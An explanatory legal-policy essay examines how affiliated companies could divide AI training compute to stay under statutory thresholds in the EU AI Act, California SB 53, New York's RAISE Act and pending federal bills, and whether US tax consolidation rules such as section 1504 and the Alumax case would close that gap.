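# Counting AI training compute across affiliated companies, and whether tax consolidation rules would stop threshold splitting

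## Compute thresholds and how a company could divide itself to stay under them

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation set in law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an artificial intelligence model takes on duties such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and protecting it from theft. A developer that stays below the threshold has far fewer duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one such threshold. A US executive order set another until President Trump revoked it in 2025, and American state legislators have drafted more.

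One business can consist of dozens of companies, and the law treats each of them as a separate person with its own property, contracts and duties. If a statute counts only what each company does by itself, the owners can use threshold splitting, which means dividing the work among several companies so that none of them reaches the legal threshold, without changing anything else.

Tax law has dealt with the same tactic for generations. Tax breaks for small companies give a large business a reason to split into many small ones, so tax codes contain detailed rules on when separate companies count as one. Some of these rules let companies choose to be treated as a group, and others require it. How well they would work against the splitting of training compute depends on what a compute law counts and how the companies are linked.

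### What training compute measures

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts while it works through data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this adjustment takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second correspond to the car's speed. People who know the field well still confuse the two. For example, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the 10^26 threshold in a vetoed California bill as a figure "per second", though the bill counted a total.

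*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000 of these chips a full year, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of the rated speed.

There is less agreement about which operations to count. Developers first train a model on a very large, general body of data, which is called pre-training, and then refine it in several later stages. Heim and Koessler advise counting only pre-training, partly because the later stages usually took about 1 percent as much compute when they wrote. The EU Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent for the later stages, with many observers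 expecting more. They also ask whether operations lost in a failed run should count when the developer restarts it. There is no agreed standard for what to count, and the choice can determine whether a developer near the threshold is above it.

Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, because researchers have found that a model's errors fall in a fairly regular way as its training compute increases, and its abilities tend to improve too, though less smoothly. A developer can estimate the total before training begins, since it has to budget for chips, and a cloud company can help check the total afterwards, since it bills by chip-hours. Tests of a model's abilities would address the real concern more directly, but they come late, cost more and have no standard form. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also leaves out universities and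 small firms. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is suitable as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and that the choice of safeguards should rest on better evidence.

The debate has centered on two compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the revoked US executive order used a threshold of 10^26. More models exceed each threshold every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so many developers will at some point be close enough to a threshold to choose whether to stay under it.

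Heim and Koessler argue that one merit of training compute as a measure is that it resists circumvention, because a developer that uses less compute to escape the rule gets a weaker and less worrying model. This is a good argument when a developer shrinks its training run, but it doesn't apply when the developer keeps the run the same and changes which company carries it out, because moving a model to another legal entity doesn't make it less capable.

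### One model, one developer, one cluster, one customer

Whether company boundaries matter at all depends on the unit that the law counts.

If a compute threshold applies to each model, every operation that went into the model counts toward a single total, whoever paid for the chips, so a developer gains nothing by registering more companies. But the statute must also assign duties to someone, and a drafter may assign them only to a company that has *itself* used more than the threshold amount. How the compute is divided among companies then matters again, even though the rule appears to count by model.

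Models are also hard to count. Ball argued separately, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the idea of "the model" as a single finished object may become outdated as researchers look for ways to let models keep learning after release. He and Ramakrishnan propose counting by developer instead. Their sample statute would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A developer-level threshold avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins, but it makes coverage depend on how a business is divided into companies. If a business spends $1.6 billion equally through four companies, each spends $400 million and none exceeds the threshold.

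Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that developers might set up several entities and divide the spending among them. They reply that other fields of law already deal with this tactic, and they cite veil piercing (a court's power to disregard the company form when owners abuse it), the joining of related estates in bankruptcy, the "integrated enterprise" test in labor law and the common-control tests in banking. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious, which is probably true. But an official who notices a split still needs a legal ground for combining the entities' spending, and the sample wording, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call illustrative, has no provision on affiliates. Veil piercing is also a poor basis for a reporting duty, because a court applies it afterwards, to one set of facts, while a developer needs to know before the training run whether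 it must report.

A law can also set thresholds for computing clusters, the large linked sets of chips used for training. The revoked US order had a separate reporting threshold for clusters. Heim and Koessler point out that it measured capacity per second rather than the compute used in training, and a cluster has that capacity whether its owner trains models on it, runs finished ones or leaves it idle. Sharing a cluster among four affiliates does not make it smaller, so it would not avoid the threshold. The drafter must therefore define a cluster's physical boundary, including when chips in two buildings count as one cluster.

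The remaining unit is the customer of a cloud company, which rents out computing power. Several proposals would have cloud companies identify customers who buy enough to train a large model. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) warns that a single entity may pose as several customers, or may use shell companies to hide who ultimately owns it. Company boundaries therefore matter a great deal when compute is counted by customer. The cloud company has to work out which customers share an owner, but as an outsider it has no right to inspect any company's share register.

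A US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 combines two of these units. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other listed countries. This measure rates chip capacity, regardless of how long a training run lasts. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share resources and balance work as a whole. It also covers customers whose *ultimate parent* has its headquarters in a listed country, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule said it was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions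 through data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026). American regulators therefore already look past the company that signs the contract when they regulate computing power, but they do so to establish where a customer belongs, which is easier than deciding which companies' FLOP to add together.

### Dividing the ownership and dividing the work

Threshold splitting is easy to confuse with another kind of evasion, in which customers spread a training run over several data centers or cloud companies so that no one supplier sees all of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) discusses this second kind and calls it "structuring", a term from finance for breaking up a payment to keep each part below a reporting limit.

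A company can divide its work in this way without creating a new legal entity or changing its name. A test of ownership would not help, because it would only confirm that this is one company. The regulator needs to know where the operations took place. Suppliers would have to pool their information to show this, and the know-your-customer proposal notes that US antitrust law may restrict them from doing so.

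In the reverse case, four companies with the same owner rent chips from the same supplier in the same building, under their own names, and keep perfect records. No operation is hidden, but each company is still below the threshold because nobody has the legal authority to add their four totals together. Tax law might help only with this second problem, since its rules on groups determine which companies belong together, not where a computation ran.

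Finding more cloud providers is also harder than registering more companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* observes that as training runs grow, a customer who splits one across providers needs more of them, and the world has a limited number of large ones. Registering another company takes only a form and a fee, although moving staff, chips and contracts into it is much harder.

### The vocabulary of company groups

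A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, which normally holds more than half of the votes. Sister companies have the same owners but don't own one another. Two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controller.

Ownership has two measures, voting power and share value, which are often equal. Voting power is the fraction of all shareholder votes that an owner can cast, especially in choosing the directors. Share value is the fraction of the total worth of a company's shares that the owner's holding represents. The two are equal in a company with a single class of shares. They differ when a company issues shares with extra votes or with none. A founder can then keep most of the votes with a tenth of the value, and an investor can provide half the money and have no vote. Control in fact, a broader idea than either measure, is the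 power to direct a company's decisions by any means, including a contract, with or without a majority of shares.

Consolidation treats a group of companies as one taxpayer, with one return or one tax base. Aggregation leaves the companies separate and adds their amounts together only to test one threshold. A compute law would seem to need only aggregation and someone responsible for reporting the total, since it has no profits and losses to merge.

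### The example group

Ownership tests are easier to compare when they are all applied to the same hypothetical business. Its parent company, P, does no training, and P's founder owns 60 percent of P. Four companies, A, B, C and D, do the training. Each uses 4×10^25 FLOP, and the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP.

| Company | Who owns it | Its tie to P | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P owns 100% | Wholly owned subsidiary | 4×10^25 FLOP |
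| B | P owns 79% by votes and by value | Majority-owned subsidiary | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| C | P holds non-voting shares worth 49%; outside investors hold the rest and all the votes | P directs C's training by contract | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| D | P's founder owns 100% | Sister company of P | 4×10^25 FLOP |

A is the easy case, and any useful test must catch it. P's stake in B is 79 percent, one percentage point below what US tax law requires before a company can join a consolidated group. P controls what C trains even though it cannot elect any of C's directors. D's only formal tie to P is that the same person owns both.

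Two of the companies together reach 8×10^25, which is still under the threshold, and three reach 1.2×10^26, which is over it. A test therefore catches this business only if it groups at least three of the four companies. A plain majority-of-shares test would group only A and B, leaving the business under the threshold.

The business can use its four companies in two ways.

In the shared-model variant, the four companies take turns training one model, using 1.6×10^26 FLOP in total. A model-level threshold that counts every operation covers this model regardless of who owns the companies, leaving only the question of which company must report. If the law counts only the operations each company performed itself, each is at 4×10^25 FLOP and the law needs an aggregation rule. If it counts only pre-training, and the work of B, C and D does not qualify, even a perfect aggregation rule leaves the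 total at A's 4×10^25 FLOP. No ownership test can fix this, because the problem is in the definition of training compute.

In the separate-models variant, each of the four companies trains its own model with 4×10^25 FLOP. Each model is well below 10^26 FLOP, and the sum of the four figures is not the training compute of any one model. The companies could together cross only a developer-level threshold, here a limit of 10^26 FLOP on all the compute one developer uses in a period.

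Whether the business has evaded anything in this second variant is debatable. Someone who thinks the danger lies in very capable models can say the law has worked, since the owners have four middling models instead of one powerful one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would disagree, because they think much of the risk comes from the firm as a whole, including how it guards its research secrets, whether it screens its staff, and what happens when it runs dozens of small models together. On that view, P and its companies are one large developer that has avoided a law written for large developers.

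The level of the threshold also matters. At the EU's 10^25 FLOP, every company in the separate-models variant would exceed the threshold on its own. The owners would have to split the same 1.6×10^26 FLOP equally among sixteen companies to keep each from exceeding it, while four companies are more than enough at a threshold of 10^26.

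## Whose compute the present AI laws count

California and New York both have laws that set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and define "affiliate". Both laws deal with threshold splitting for revenue, but whether they also do so for compute depends on how a court would read a few short phrases.

### Affiliates count for revenue

Governor Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, which sets two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" uses more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, and it must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in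 the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same two tiers in nearly the same words. The bill as first passed covered only developers that spent $100 million or more on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A March 2026 amendment replaced that test for large developers with California's revenue test, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

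Both laws define affiliates by control, whether direct or through intermediaries, but neither defines control.

The affiliate clause is useful when one company trains models and a sister company sells access to them. If company A sells nothing and its sister takes in $800 million a year, then without the clause A would have no revenue and would stay in the lower tier. This matters a good deal in New York, because the Act's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large frontier developers.

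But the clause applies only to a company that is already a frontier developer, and that status depends on compute. If an official finds that none of A, B, C and D is a frontier developer, the official does not add up their revenue, even if it totals $50 billion. Neither law has a clause that expressly adds up affiliates' compute.

### The compute definitions, phrase by phrase

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model identically. The compute counted toward their threshold of 10^26 operations includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The original run counts no matter who carried it out. For later changes, the text refers to "the developer", but it isn't clear who that is when several companies work on a model in turn.

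In the shared-model variant, A starts a model and B, C and D continue training it in turn. If each company is "the developer" of its own stage, all four stages count and the total is 1.6×10^26 FLOP. If only D counts as "the developer" when deciding whether D has a frontier model, the total is A's original run plus D's own stage, or 8×10^25 FLOP, and the finished model is not a frontier model.

A regulator has a good answer to this if the companies only take turns at pre-training. Moving a half-finished run to other chips does not start a new run, so everything up to the end of pre-training is still part of "the original training run". The answer is weaker if D's stage is reinforcement learning, which the text lists among the later changes.

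The definition of a frontier developer is a bigger obstacle. It requires a person who has trained a frontier model, or "initiated the training of" one, and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of compute on it. Intended use counts so that duties can begin before the run is finished. But the compute has to be that person's own. Even if everyone agrees that the model took 1.6×10^26 FLOP and is a frontier model, on this reading none of the companies is a frontier developer, because each has used and intends to use only 4×10^25.

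The phrase about the person's own compute protects people who fine-tune other developers' models, though it looks like a drafting mistake. A startup might download an open model trained with 1.5×10^26 FLOP and add 10^22 of its own. The resulting model would have well over 10^26 operations behind it, and without the phrase, the startup could have to file the same reports as the laboratory that built the original. Simply deleting the phrase would close the gap for P's companies but create this problem for everyone who fine-tunes.

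### New York's "group of persons acting in concert"

The two laws differ on the meaning of "person". The New York Act defines the word to include companies, partnerships, joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". P, its founder and the four companies easily fit that last category because they pass one model along on an agreed schedule. Treated as one person, they have trained the model using 1.6×10^26 FLOP, so the Act covers the whole business. It does not specify which member of the group must file the reports or pay a fine.

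This test depends on conduct, not ownership. D would not meet it just by having the same owner as P, and two unrelated laboratories that pooled their chips to train one model could also be acting in concert. A regulator would need evidence of a joint plan. A shared model provides much of it, since someone has to pass the unfinished model from one company to the next.

Two textual arguments count against the group reading. The definition of "affiliate" treats a company and its affiliates as separate persons, which makes little sense if working together makes them a single person. The legislature also wrote "together with its affiliates" into the revenue test but left it out of the compute test, and courts often treat such differences as deliberate. Both arguments have some force, but the revenue clause would still serve a purpose under the group reading, because it covers affiliates that take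 no part in training, such as a sales company. The words about acting in concert would also have very little effect if they did not cover companies working to a common plan on a single model.

SB 53 matches the RAISE Act on affiliates and later modifications, and it also uses the phrase "has used, or intends to use". Its definitions do not include "person", so a California court would have to use a more general meaning, which covers companies but does not clearly cover several companies acting together.

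The remaining route, open in both states, is to treat P itself as the developer. P trains nothing, but it may have "initiated" the training, and one can argue that it used the computing of the companies that trained on its orders, as a builder uses a subcontractor's crane. The argument is easy to make for A and plausible for C, where a contract lets P direct the training. It is weak for D, which may take its orders from the founder personally. If a regulator could show that P directed A, B and C, P's total would be 1.2×10^26 FLOP, and P would be a frontier developer.

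| Reading, in the shared-model variant | Compute that counts | Whom the law covers | Where the wording allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's total takes in only A's original run and one other company's changes | At most 8×10^25 | Nobody, as there is no frontier model | Both states |
| All four stages count toward the model, but each company has used only its own compute | 1.6×10^26 for the model, 4×10^25 for each company | Nobody, as there is no frontier developer | Both states |
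| P initiated the training and used the computing of companies it directs | 1.2×10^26 or more | P | Both states |
| The companies are a group acting in concert | 1.6×10^26 | The whole group, as one person | New York |

None of this stops threshold splitting when the affiliates train separate models. Both laws count the operations behind each model separately, so even if New York treats the whole business as one person, that person has trained no frontier model.

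New York is better placed to settle the doubts about the shared model. Its Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules, and could use them to explain what acting in concert means before a case arises. The office's authority to add affiliates' compute directly would be weaker, because the statute itself defines a frontier developer. An earlier draft of California's law let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covers, but legislators removed that power, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records. The state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. It has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check.

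### What New York will learn about owners

The RAISE Act also requires large frontier developers to disclose who owns them. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 does not require this. Under the RAISE Act, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of the fees owed.

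If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must list every beneficial owner of 5 percent or more of the developer, meaning anyone who benefits from such a stake even if the shares are in another name. It must also list anyone who held such a stake in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company or parent, the list covers only holders of 50 percent or more.

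If all four companies in the example group were private and had to file, their statements would reveal the group's structure. A's and B's would list P. C's probably would too, because the Act refers to an "interest" of 5 percent, not only to voting shares. D's would list the founder, and so would A's if the office counted holdings through P. But if C were publicly traded, its statement would not have to list P, because P's 49 percent stake is below the 50 percent threshold that would then apply.

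Only large frontier developers file the statement. A business that has split its compute successfully contains no frontier developer, so it files nothing and the state learns nothing about its owners. The statement also lists the developer's owners but not its sister companies or subsidiaries. If only A had to file, the office would learn about P but would have to ask separately whether P owned anything else. The disclosure is therefore most useful against splitting when a regulator already knows of one company in the group.

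### The European Union counts by model

The EU AI Act avoids much of this trouble because it counts compute by model and places duties on whoever brings the model to market. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk based on the cumulative compute used to train it, including in later stages. The duties fall on the "provider", the person or body that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. It does not matter how much of the compute the provider used itself.

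Each company in the example group exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP alone, so testing the rule against splitting requires smaller numbers. If each of the four companies instead uses 4×10^24 FLOP on the shared model, the total is 1.6×10^25. Whichever company places the model on the EU market is then the provider of a model with systemic risk, so splitting the training among the four does not avoid the rule.

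A rule this broad could cover a startup that fine-tunes a large open model, so the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a rule of thumb for modifiers. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The American phrase "has used, or intends to use" also protects small modifiers, but the Commission's test compares the modification with the original model. When several organizations develop a model together, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider. In the example group, that could well be P.

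Neither the Act nor the guidelines add up the compute that sister companies use to train separate models. If A, B, C and D each trained a separate model with 4×10^24 FLOP, the presumption would not apply to any of the models. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users, but it must do so one model at a time.

### The revoked US order

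The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. Until the department wrote its own definition, the threshold was 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

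In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule. Any US person, including a company, would have had to notify it each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that the person was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Like the state laws, the proposal left unclear whether four companies taking turns training one model were conducting one run or four and, if it was one run, who was conducting it. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

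### The 2026 bills in Congress

Other laws are likely to copy the wording of the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares state bills with the EU Act, observes that the strictest state proposals have failed while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. It suggests that Congress could use the modest ones as a model. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 already largely follows the state definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also adds a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. Any law that uses the state definitions will have the same gap for affiliates' compute.

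The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closer to adding up affiliates' compute than anything in the state laws, because it counts their combined spending on AI development. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan lead the bill's sponsors, and *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, among others, on July 23. A developer is "large" under the bill if, over the past 36 months, it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the revenue figure is $5 billion and the spending figure is $10 billion. The spending test covers training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation.

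Like the state laws, though, the bill adds affiliates' figures only for a company that is already a frontier developer. Suppose A, B, C and D have each spent $400 million over the 36 months on a separate model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Their combined $1.6 billion exceeds the $1 billion threshold but has no effect, because none of them has trained a frontier model.

The bill may work better than the state laws in the shared-model variant. It doesn't require that the person "has used" the compute, as the state laws do. Its definition of a frontier developer covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold. If that quantity is all the compute used to train the model, every company that took part in the training is a frontier developer. If it is only the entity's own contribution, none of them is, and the bill has no language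 on groups acting in concert that could cover them instead.

Its definition of "affiliate" is also flawed. It covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", whereas the state laws cover direct and indirect control. Read literally, it leaves out a parent that holds its subsidiary directly, as P holds A. The sponsors can't have meant this, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the tiers as "measured with affiliates". But any aggregation rule should cover such an easy case without relying on a court to repair the text.

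According to the same summary, the bill would bar states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations for catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and its targets include SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would keep a version of New York's ownership disclosure, with yearly renewal and a penalty of $10,000 a day. It would not keep New York's definition of "person", so if it displaced the state law, it would remove the clearest existing ground for treating several companies as one developer of a shared model. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have a separate draft that would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

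### A threshold on the developer

All the American texts above start from a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop that test and use only their $1 billion threshold for a developer's yearly spending. They object to compute thresholds mainly because small models have become too good. They point to OpenAI's o1-mini of 2024, which outperformed many much larger models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the proposed thresholds. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the list of leading models, so lawmakers would need to revise the trigger less often.

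One of their examples closely fits the separate-models variant. A developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Neither is especially alarming alone, but running them together creates the risk. If the agent belonged to A and the biology model to D, and each took 4×10^25 FLOP to train, the existing laws would cover neither model and neither company. A developer-level threshold could cover both, provided it treated A and D as one developer.

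It is uncertain whether Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition would count affiliates' spending together, because it has no affiliate clause. They do write that regulation should target corporate entities or, in some cases, "closely related groups of entities", and their conclusion mentions related entities acting in concert, which is very close to the New York wording. One could also argue that, under the definition, P itself "plans to spend" whatever it budgets for the companies it directs. The state laws leave open the same argument about P, but they count operations rather than dollars.

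The two authors also suggest that the trigger could count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a compute threshold for a single model. They describe another mixed design as a possible intermediate step, in which a developer that has trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP would take on duties for its whole business. The state laws are already close to this, since a large frontier developer's safety plan must cover internal governance and the protection of unreleased models.

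A spending test can catch laboratories that the revenue tests in California and New York miss, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell can spend billions and still have less than $500 million in revenue, even with every affiliate's revenue included. But a spending test is easier to split than a threshold on one model, because companies can have separate research budgets without sharing a model. Adding "together with its affiliates" to the sample definition would recombine four $400 million budgets into $1.6 billion, if all four companies count as affiliates. A and B would almost certainly qualify, and D probably would, through the founder. P has no votes in C, so whether C qualifies would depend on how the law defines control.

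## The US test of 80 percent of votes and value

The state AI laws define an affiliate by control but do not define control. US tax law instead uses a test based on percentages of stock, set out in section 1504 of the Internal Revenue Code. Corporations that pass the test form an "affiliated group" and may file a consolidated income tax return.

One reason to file together is that a group can set one member's loss against another's profit, as the Journal of Accountancy's *Defining an Affiliated Group* (1999) explains. If one company loses $100 million in a year when another earns $100 million, the two have no taxable income as a group, but the second would owe tax on its full profit if they filed separately. The code's chapter on *Consolidated Returns* (2006) calls joint filing a "privilege", and a group that passes the test can decline it.

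### The parent and the chain

A group begins with a common parent, which must be a corporation of a permitted type. The parent must directly own stock in at least one other permitted corporation. That stock must carry at least 80 percent of the total voting power and make up at least 80 percent of the total value, so a parent with all the votes but only 79 percent of the value fails the test.

Any other corporation joins the group if companies already in it directly own enough of its stock to meet the same two percentages. Suppose P owns 80 percent of a company S1, and S1 owns 80 percent of a company S2. P owns no S2 stock itself, but S2 belongs to P's group because S1 is a member and owns enough of S2. P's economic share of S2 is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, but the section does not multiply the stakes in this way. A third link at 80 percent would reduce P's share of the last company in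 the chain to about 51 percent, and a fourth to about 41 percent, so a company can be a member of the group even if outsiders have a claim to most of its profits.

The test also combines members' holdings. If P owned 50 percent of a company and A owned another 30 percent, their combined 80 percent would bring that company into the group.

The chain rule is the easiest part of section 1504 for a compute law to borrow. It would stop a developer from avoiding the law by putting holding companies between the parent and the laboratory. A rule that multiplied the stakes would exclude S2, because the parent's stake would come to only 64 percent. The group's return also includes all of a member's income, not just the parent's share. If a law counted compute the same way, all of S2's operations would count. That seems right, since whoever directs S2's training directs all of it.

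### Why the percentage is so high

Consolidation began partly as a defense against splitting. According to *The Taxation of Intercompany Income*, an article from about 1940 by a former Solicitor of Internal Revenue, the 1917 tax was based on a company's invested capital as well as its income, and would have produced "fantastic results" if related companies had filed separately. The government required them to file together for the years 1917 to 1920. The Senate Finance Committee argued in 1918 that joint filing prevented evasion that nothing else could block, though its main reason was that a single business should be taxed as one.

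From 1921, affiliated companies could choose to file a consolidated tax return. Congress abolished this option in 1934 for all companies except railroads, after Senator Borah and others argued that it favored big holding companies over independent firms. Congress later restored it.

For many years a parent needed 95 percent of a subsidiary's votes and 95 percent of each class of its non-voting stock, excluding some preferred stock. Congress reduced the figure to 80 percent in the tax code of 1954. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-34* (1956) describes a parent that owned between 80 and 95 percent of each of 22 subsidiaries, all of which had always filed separately. Under the lower threshold, all 22 became members of its group at the start of 1954 without any change in ownership.

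The test of total value dates from 1984. Until then, a parent could meet the voting requirement with shares that had many votes but little value. *The Definition of Voting Stock and the Computation of Voting Power* (Lazar, 1997) quotes a Senate floor statement that taxpayers were consolidating with companies in which they held less than 30 percent of the value. Profitable corporations were in effect buying other companies' tax losses. Congress responded by also requiring 80 percent of the value, although the transition rules printed with the U.S. Code's *Definitions* let one maker of binding and laminating equipment stay in its parent's group at 55 percent.

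A high ownership requirement makes sense for tax consolidation. Companies want to join a group to share losses, so Congress excludes any company that the parent doesn't almost fully own. Under a compute threshold, a developer would instead want its laboratories to stay outside the group. A higher ownership requirement would therefore make splitting easier, even though it protects tax revenue.

The value requirement would be particularly harmful, because P could remove a laboratory from the group by selling outsiders non-voting common stock worth 21 percent of it, while keeping every vote and choosing the whole board. Congress's rules against company splitting, in the Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules*, avoid this problem for parents and subsidiaries by requiring 80 percent of the votes *or* of the value.

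### Counting votes, and the Alumax case

Section 1504 does not define voting power. Courts and the IRS have usually measured it by the power to elect directors, as Lazar explains, so a class of stock counts as voting stock if it helps choose the board, even if it has no other vote. In an example from Mondaq's *To vote or not to vote that is the question*, someone who owns 90 percent of a class that elects seven of ten directors has 63 percent of the voting power.

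A class of stock with few votes can therefore determine whether companies may consolidate. In a 1948 ruling that Lazar describes, a company owned all of a subsidiary's common stock and 55.5 percent of its preferred stock. The preferred stock elected one of seven directors. If the common stock elected the other six, the parent had about 93.6 percent of the voting power. The IRS refused consolidation because the law then required 95 percent.

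Counting directors works only if the directors can run the company. The leading case on this point is the Eleventh Circuit's *Alumax Inc. and Consolidated Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999). A company called Amax and a group of Japanese investors owned Alumax, an aluminum manufacturer in Atlanta. For ten years the two sides had equal votes and dividends.

At the beginning of 1984 they gave each of Amax's common shares four votes, though each side kept the same number of shares. Amax chose four of the six voting directors, who had two votes each, and the Japanese side chose the other two, who had one vote each. Amax's directors therefore had eight of the board's ten votes, exactly 80 percent. Amax included Alumax in its consolidated return for 1984 to 1986, and Alumax used the losses of Amax's other subsidiaries to reduce its taxable profit.

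The owners had also agreed on limits to Amax's power:

- The directors chosen by each side had to approve six kinds of decision separately. These were mergers, liquidation, the choice or dismissal of the chief executive, purchases or sales of large assets, capital spending above $30 million, and unusual loans to affiliates. The shareholders had to approve the same matters separately.
- A Japanese-chosen director could object to any other decision. If the Japanese company behind the director confirmed the objection within 14 days, the decision had no effect unless Amax convinced a panel of arbitrators that it would not materially harm the Japanese investment. If Amax lost, the Japanese side could buy its shares at a discount.
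- Alumax had to pay out 35 percent of its net income in dividends, and the Japanese investors received four-fifths of that money.

The IRS decided that Amax did not have 80 percent of the voting power. Alumax argued that "voting power" meant only the power to elect directors with 80 percent of the board's votes. The dispute was over about $129 million in tax, and Alumax lost in the Tax Court and on appeal.

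The appeal judges found that the statute leaves open the question "Power to do what?" Earlier courts had counted directors because directors normally manage the business and a large majority normally controls the board. If the owners' agreement removes these conditions, the number of directors each owner elects no longer shows who runs the company. The judges gave the example of a board that can act only unanimously, where electing 80 percent of the directors gives an owner no more power than electing half of an ordinary board. On the six reserved matters, Amax's share of the power was effectively 50 percent. The judges added that the veto could influence decisions even when unused, since directors would tend to avoid proposals that the Japanese side opposed.

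Under a transition rule, the court applied the old test, which had no value requirement. Amax, with half of the common shares and a fifth of the dividends, would almost certainly fail today's test on value alone. The court's reasoning about votes still matters for a parent that meets the value requirement.

If a compute law adopted this reasoning, developers would be the ones pointing to the vetoes. P could own 85 percent of a laboratory and give the owner of the other 15 percent a veto over the chief executive, large purchases of chips and any merger. P could then cite *Alumax* to argue that it lacked 80 percent of the voting power, even if the minority owner never used the veto. The court also gave no list or numerical test for when restrictions bring a parent's voting power below 80 percent, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have plenty of room to argue.

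The judges gave more weight to the actual power to run a business than to a formal count of votes, but only to keep a company out of a group. Their reasoning is attractive for a compute rule, but it could not bring in C, whose training P directs by contract. Section 1504 still requires stock with 80 percent of the votes, which a contract does not provide.

### Preferred stock and changes in value

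Section 1504 excludes one common kind of preferred stock, which Lazar calls "plain, vanilla preferred stock". This stock has no vote and cannot be converted into another class. Its dividend is limited and comes ahead of dividends on common stock, and it gives the holder no significant share in the company's growth. If the company redeems the stock or liquidates, the holder receives no more than the issue price plus a reasonable premium.

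The US test ignores plain preferred stock, whose holders are in much the same position as lenders. If the stock counted, membership in the group would depend on how a subsidiary raises money. Suppose P owns all of a laboratory's common stock, worth $700 million, and outsiders hold $300 million of plain preferred stock. P has 100 percent of the value under the test, but would have only 70 percent if the preferred stock counted. A compute rule that measured value would need the same exclusion, or a developer could take a laboratory out of the group by having it issue preferred stock that is really a loan.

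Preferred stock that converts into common stock, which startup investors usually hold, does count. A laboratory that sold investors enough of this stock to make up 21 percent of its value would leave the group, even if its parent kept every vote.

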